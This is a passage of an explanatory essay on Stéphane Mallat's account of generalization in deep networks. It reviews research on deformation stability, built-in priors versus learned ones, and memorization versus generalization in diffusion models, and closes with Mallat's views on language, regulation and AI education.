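Deformation stability matters on real images, but networks seem to acquire much of it during training. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021), Petrini, Favero, Geiger and Wyart measured how much a network's output changes under a small deformation, divided by how much it changes under random noise of the same size. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was about 0.2 times the square root of this ratio, or about 6% at a ratio of 0.1 and 2% at 0.01. Before training, the ratio was close to 1, meaning the networks were about as sensitive to deformations as to noise. The result supports Mallat's choice of symmetry, although the correlation doesn't show that stability causes accuracy. It also suggests that designers don't have to build the stability in.

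More data can overcome a wrong prior. Xiao and Pennington gave each pixel position in ImageNet its own random rotation of the three colour values, the same for every image. This preserves the layout of the image, but a red patch no longer looks the same everywhere, as weight sharing assumes it does. The error of a 101-layer residual network fell slowly up to about 200,000 images, then much faster, with an exponent of 0.49, compared with 0.41 on normal images. The rotations lowered the accuracy of the largest network they tested by only about one percentage point.

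The set of such rotations has 150,528 dimensions, close to the number of images at which learning sped up. Xiao and Pennington suggest that a network needs at least about one extra example for each dimension of the wrong symmetry. By the same count, overcoming arbitrary rotations of the whole pixel space would take about ten billion images. If this rule holds, replacing weight sharing takes fairly little extra data, but replacing locality takes far more.

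Learning and built-in priors also depend on each other. On CIFAR-10, networks trained in the ordinary way did better than the infinitely wide ones only when the architecture suited the data. In the random hierarchy model, networks that matched the hierarchy exactly still failed when the training method prevented them from learning features.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) compared transformers with and without built-in geometric symmetries on simulated interactions between rigid bodies. The transformers with built-in symmetries needed less data. Ordinary transformers could close this gap with enough training on randomly transformed copies of the examples, but the symmetric ones performed better at every amount of computation tested. Using transformed copies also introduces a prior, since someone has to choose which transformations to apply.

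In recent work on language, too, a built-in structure saves data if it fits the problem but can hold a model back if it does not. Cagnetta and colleagues found in 2025 that convolutional networks learned faster than transformers on artificial grammars whose structure matches the convolutional networks' own. Das and colleagues found that tree-grams beat shallow transformers of the same size on short contexts, but deep transformers did better on long ones.

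Researchers disagree about where locality in diffusion models comes from. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute it to the architecture. They show that a denoiser restricted to small patches and treating all positions alike produces new images by combining patches from the training set, and that its outputs closely match those of trained convolutional models. Lukoianov and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to correlations between pixels, because they find similar locality in the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure. Training the same architecture on images with artificial long-range correlations would help decide between these explanations. If the data are responsible, the trained model should start to use distant pixels.

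### Whether Mallat's thesis remains testable

Mallat can accept that networks learn many of these regularities, since his 2016 framework already allows for learned filters. *How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) describes this possibility using functions of the form f(x) = h(g(x)), where g removes the variation that a symmetry makes irrelevant. If the designer knows the symmetry, g can be fixed in advance and the network only has to learn h. Otherwise it has to learn both, which is feasible if g is smooth enough. For rotation invariance, for example, g(x) = ‖x‖² is very smooth and leaves h with a single variable.

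This reply can make the thesis too easy to defend. Every classification function has an enormous number of symmetries, because any rearrangement of the images within each class leaves the answers unchanged. Saying after the fact that a network found the function's symmetries therefore explains nothing. The broader claim that successful learning requires some regularity is also easy to defend, because it follows from the theorems about the curse of dimensionality.

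Mallat's thesis can be tested when he specifies the regularities in advance, as he does with small deformations. Petrini and colleagues found that accurate networks are more stable to deformation than inaccurate ones, as the thesis predicts. A network that classified natural images as well as the best ones but was sensitive to small deformations would be strong evidence against it.

To test whether designers need to supply the priors, researchers could train networks on increasingly large sets of natural images, without local filters, weight sharing or transformed copies of the images. They would measure accuracy and deformation stability at each size, then retrain some of the networks with a penalty that keeps them from becoming stable. If the networks become stable without help and the penalty reduces their accuracy, Mallat is right about the regularity, but designers do not have to build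 it in. If the penalty does not affect accuracy, the accuracy must come from something else.

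## What the argument says about the limits of generalization

Examples alone never determine a function in high dimension, so a network's outputs on inputs far from those examples come from its prior. The network generalizes only as far as that prior matches the problem, whether the designer built it in or training produced it.

Anyone who wants to guarantee more than a network's average error therefore has to name the regularity behind its answers. Testing a trained network on 10,000 fresh examples gives its average error rate to within 1.6 percentage points, with 99% confidence and no assumption about f, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test examples. A bound for one particular input requires more information, such as a known Lipschitz constant and the distance to the nearest example.

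### Too few examples, the wrong prior and unfamiliar data

A network can do badly on new data for three separate reasons. First, if it has too few examples, its answers depend on chance features of the training set. This is called variance, and more data reduces it. Second, if its prior does not suit the problem, the network learns a poor approximation or needs much more data to overcome the prior. Third, even with plenty of data and a suitable prior, it can fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

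The covering argument gives the number of examples needed to fill a region and assumes that new inputs fall inside that region. A strong prior may extend predictions beyond the region, but the examples cannot confirm that the prior still holds there. For instance, a spring under a light load stretches in proportion to the load. A learner that assumes proportionality can predict the effect of every light load from one measurement, but no number of measurements with light loads will reveal the weight at which the spring gives way. Mallat defines generalization as accuracy on data of the same type as the examples, so his argument does not address this kind of failure.

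### When networks stop memorizing

Diffusion models make it possible to measure variance separately from a mismatched prior. Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat (2023) did this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* by training networks on separate sets of images.

Each network receives a noisy image y, which is a clean image x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and estimates x. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y. Subtracting y from this average and dividing by σ² gives the score, which points in the direction where the probability density of noisy images increases fastest. A diffusion model follows the score to turn noise into an image. A network that denoised optimally at every noise level would have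 learned the density p(x) exactly.

But a training set is finite, and the denoiser with the lowest training error is the one that would be optimal if the training images were the only images that existed. A diffusion model that uses this denoiser can only reproduce those images.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, after removing near-duplicates. Their network was a 7.6-million-parameter U-Net, a convolutional network that reduces an image to coarser resolutions and then builds it back up. They trained pairs of these networks on non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 images each, then had both networks in a pair generate images from the same starting noise.

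With up to 100 images, each network produced near-copies of pictures from its own training set. With 1,000, the output resembled a distorted training image. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which did not resemble the faces in either set. The denoising error was also the same on training images and new ones. From some starting points, though, the two networks' paths split midway and led to different faces.

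The researchers saw the same transition with photographs of bedrooms and with a different convolutional architecture. Larger images needed more examples, but not in proportion to their size. Going from 80 by 80 to 160 by 160 pixels increased the number of examples needed by far less than going from 40 by 40 to 80 by 80.

An image of this kind has 6,400 pixels, so covering the space with cells of side 0.1 would take 10^6,400 examples. Here, 100,000 were enough that the choice of training images stopped affecting the result. This is direct evidence of a strong prior, but it doesn't prove that the prior is correct, because two networks with the same wrong prior would also agree. The faces look realistic, which suggests that the prior suits them, but the researchers could not measure the remaining error because nobody knows the true density of face images.

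### Images that do not suit the network

To identify the prior, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how a network's output responds to small changes in the noisy image. Around any given image, the network behaves like a filter that splits the image into patterns and multiplies each by its own factor:

f(y) = Σ λ_k(y) ⟨y, e_k(y)⟩ e_k(y).

Here e_k is a pattern, ⟨y, e_k⟩ is the amount of it in the noisy image, and λ_k is close to 1 for patterns the network keeps and close to 0 for those it discards. The patterns are oscillations that follow contours and fill smooth regions, so they differ from one image to the next. The paper calls them a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. A few of them are enough to represent most of a face. This is again a form of sparsity, but with patterns adapted to each image instead of fixed wavelets.

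For artificial images made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, the smallest squared error theoretically achievable falls like σ^(2α/(α+1)) as the noise level σ decreases, where α measures the smoothness. With α = 4, halving the noise divides the error by about three. Networks trained on 100,000 such images closely matched the theoretical rates.

They did worse on a family of images that looks much simpler. Each image showed a disk on a plain background, and five numbers described it completely: two for position, one for size and two for the brightness of the disk and the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only the five directions in which the image changes as these numbers vary, which leaves an error of 5σ². A network trained on 100,000 disks found those five directions but also kept oscillating patterns along the disk's edge and in the background. It kept more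 of them as the noise fell, so the ratio of its error to the optimal error grew. A convolutional network therefore does not fully exploit low dimension even when the data have only five dimensions, which counts against the manifold hypothesis as an explanation of its success.

The network also did much worse on faces after the researchers rearranged the pixels of all 100,000 images in the same way. The rearrangement does not change the best achievable error, because an ideal denoiser could undo it first. The same number of ordinary faces had been enough, so the worse performance comes from the network's prior rather than a general shortage of data.

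The prior also depends on the architecture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the harmonic account for convolutional networks but notes that transformers do not appear to have the same bias.

### Training time as an alternative explanation

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, give more weight to when training stops. They trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale face images, each 32 by 32 pixels, and checked its output throughout training. The generated faces became realistic after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images appeared only after roughly 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 images, copying starts at roughly 300,000 steps, so stopping at 200,000 gives faces that are realistic and new. By the same figures, with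 fewer than about 330 images, copying starts before the faces become realistic.

Memorization time grew in proportion to the number of images even when every training step used the whole set. So the delay in copying with larger sets is not explained only by the network seeing each image less often.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay before memorization to the shape of the denoiser that memorizes. At low noise, this denoiser is a very jagged function, and networks tend to learn the smooth part of a function first. The smooth part is close to what unlimited data would give, while the jagged part depends on the particular training images. They derive this behaviour for Gaussian data and a two-layer network in which only the last layer learns. In this case, the learning speeds are proportional to the eigenvalues of a matrix. When the network has far more parameters than there are training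 examples, the eigenvalues that matter fall into two widely separated groups. The fast group, which does not depend on the number of examples, produces generalization, and the slow group produces memorization.

Stopping early is unnecessary if the training set is large enough for the network's size, because the network then cannot represent the jagged function. This may partly explain why, in the earlier experiment, the output resembled a training image when the network was trained on 1,000 images but not when it was trained on 100,000. Timing alone does not seem to account for the difference. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained each network for 1,000 passes through its data in batches of up to 512, so the network with 100,000 images took about a hundred times as many steps as the one with 1,000. If memorization time is proportional to the number of images, both networks had gone equally far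 towards memorizing.

In other experiments, the length of training affects where the transition falls. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) used a fixed training budget, so networks with smaller training sets trained on each image more times. For one U-Net, the share of samples that counted as new rose from 34% with 512 training images to 100% with 1,024. For a larger U-Net, it rose from 17% to 84%.

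In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) think early stopping mostly explains why large diffusion models do not memorize. They see the important open problem as what a network learns before memorization begins, and Mallat's explanation is needed there too. The training method supplies a prior by learning smooth functions first, which explains why copying comes late. It does not explain why the early, smooth solution produces convincing faces, which a poor prior would not produce.

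Stopping training early does not remove all traces of the training images either. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of separately trained networks, training each on 1,024 greyscale faces. The networks' outputs grew more alike at first, then began to drift apart, each towards its own training images, well before the error on new images reached its minimum. By the usual criterion, fewer than one sample in a thousand was a copy. Stopping when the error on new images is lowest may therefore be fine for image quality but insufficient where privacy matters.

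### What agreement between networks can miss

In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026), Maillard and Goldt ask what the agreement between two networks proves. They study a simple case in which the data are Gaussian noise in d dimensions plus extra variation of strength β along one hidden direction, which might represent a factor that affects the whole image, such as lighting. The model learns only the covariances of the data.

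Two such models start to agree once the number of examples n is comparable to d, but they identify the hidden direction only when n exceeds d/β². With β = 0.5, that takes 4d examples, and by the paper's formula the two models' outputs can already overlap by more than 90% at that point. Agreement averages over all d directions, so a single direction hardly affects it, however important it is. Maillard and Goldt found the same distinction in convolutional denoisers and in the face data of the 2023 experiment. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a network has enough examples to stop depending on particular ones, but weaker evidence that it has learned the main structure of the data.

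### A data requirement with the regularity named

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, assume locality and calculate how many training images are then enough to generalize. The main version of their model is restricted to small patches, like Kamb and Ganguli's earlier denoiser. For each pixel, the model averages that pixel's value over the training images, giving more weight to images that fit the patch better. If the patch fits only one training image, the model copies that image's pixel.

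Whether the model memorizes its training images or generalizes depends on the mutual information between the patch and the clean image, which measures how much the patch narrows down the image it came from. The model memorizes if this exceeds the natural logarithm of the number of training images and generalizes if it is smaller. Generalizing takes about 3,000 images when the mutual information is 8, and about 160,000 when it is 12. A patch reveals more when there is less noise, so the largest patch the model can use without copying shrinks as generation removes the noise.

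The requirement is mildest for images whose statistics are the same at every scale, where Hunt and colleagues find no curse of dimensionality. Natural images deviate from this by a small amount ε, about 0.1 to 0.3, and the logarithm of the number of images needed then grows like L^ε for an image L pixels wide. With L = 1,000 and ε = 0.3, L^ε is about 8, while the image has a million pixels.

This comes closer than the 2023 experiment to the kind of guarantee Mallat's argument requires. It uses two of his regularities, locality and a simple relation between scales, but applies only to a simplified model. The model's images match those of trained networks best after 10 to 30 passes through the data, and less well after that. Transformers also match the model at that stage, which suggests that they share the locality of convolutional networks even if they lack those networks' harmonic patterns.

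### Capability, language and mathematics

The curse of dimensionality does not limit what AI can do, because it affects only learners that assume nothing beyond local smoothness. Langumier (2026) reports in *« La singularité a déjà commencé »* that in 2026 AI wrote proofs faster than mathematicians could read them, and Mallat's argument does not rule this out.

It is less clear that Mallat's list of regularities covers language and mathematics. Words come in order and form phrases, sentences and chapters, so locality and scale separation have counterparts in text, but small deformations do not. Moving part of an image by a fraction of a pixel hardly changes it, whereas a word cannot move by a fraction of a word, and inserting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Locality also fits mathematics less well, because a step in a proof may depend on a lemma from many pages earlier.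 The artificial grammars of Cagnetta and colleagues are closer to text than smooth warping is, because they use discrete synonyms.

Mallat mentions language mainly as an example of what networks can do. In *From machine learning to human learning*, the abstract of a symposium talk, he lists language generation, image recognition and the prediction of physical measurements as surprising successes, but he proposes no theory of language generation. He also mentions languages in the abstract of his 2022 talk, but the applications he promises to show are in physics and image classification. His 2025 course dealt with images, sounds and scientific data, according to the Collège de France. His scattering theorems concern signals that vary over continuous time or space, and as they stand they do not apply to text.

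### Mallat on reliability, regulation and public understanding

Mallat says much remains unexplained even for images. In *Stéphane Mallat, a pioneer bridging mathematics and computer science* (CNRS News, 2025), he says the first layers of a network compute a wavelet transform. Deeper layers contain neurons that respond to something as specific as a melody or a face. He compares these layers to very rich, specialised dictionaries of patterns, whose properties scientists still understand poorly.

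This limits what anyone can guarantee about a network, because they would have to describe a regularity that may be in those layers. In his symposium abstract, Mallat calls the poor understanding of the mathematics "a major challenge if we are to guarantee its reliability".

When CNRS News asked whether AI threatens society, Mallat pointed to its benefits in medicine and named risks to privacy and from military use. He considers it crucial to "control and regulate" AI, but does not think this is the responsibility of governments alone. He argues that everyone will have to adapt to the technology, which requires "understanding AI, and not mythologizing it". He created MathAData, a programme that teaches high school mathematics through practical AI problems, with that aim.

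He has also written a short book for general readers, whose title translates as "Mathematics of a not so artificial intelligence". The publisher's description, CNRS Editions' *Mathématiques de l'Intelligence pas si Artificielle*, gives its publication date as 10 September 2026 and presents AI as a break in how people work but a continuation of older ideas about information and mastering complexity. The book combines these ideas with the story of Mallat's career, from his doctoral work on images to wavelets, his start-up and neural networks. It ends with a plea for teaching, according to FA's review (2026), in *Mathématiques de l'intelligence pas si artificielle*.
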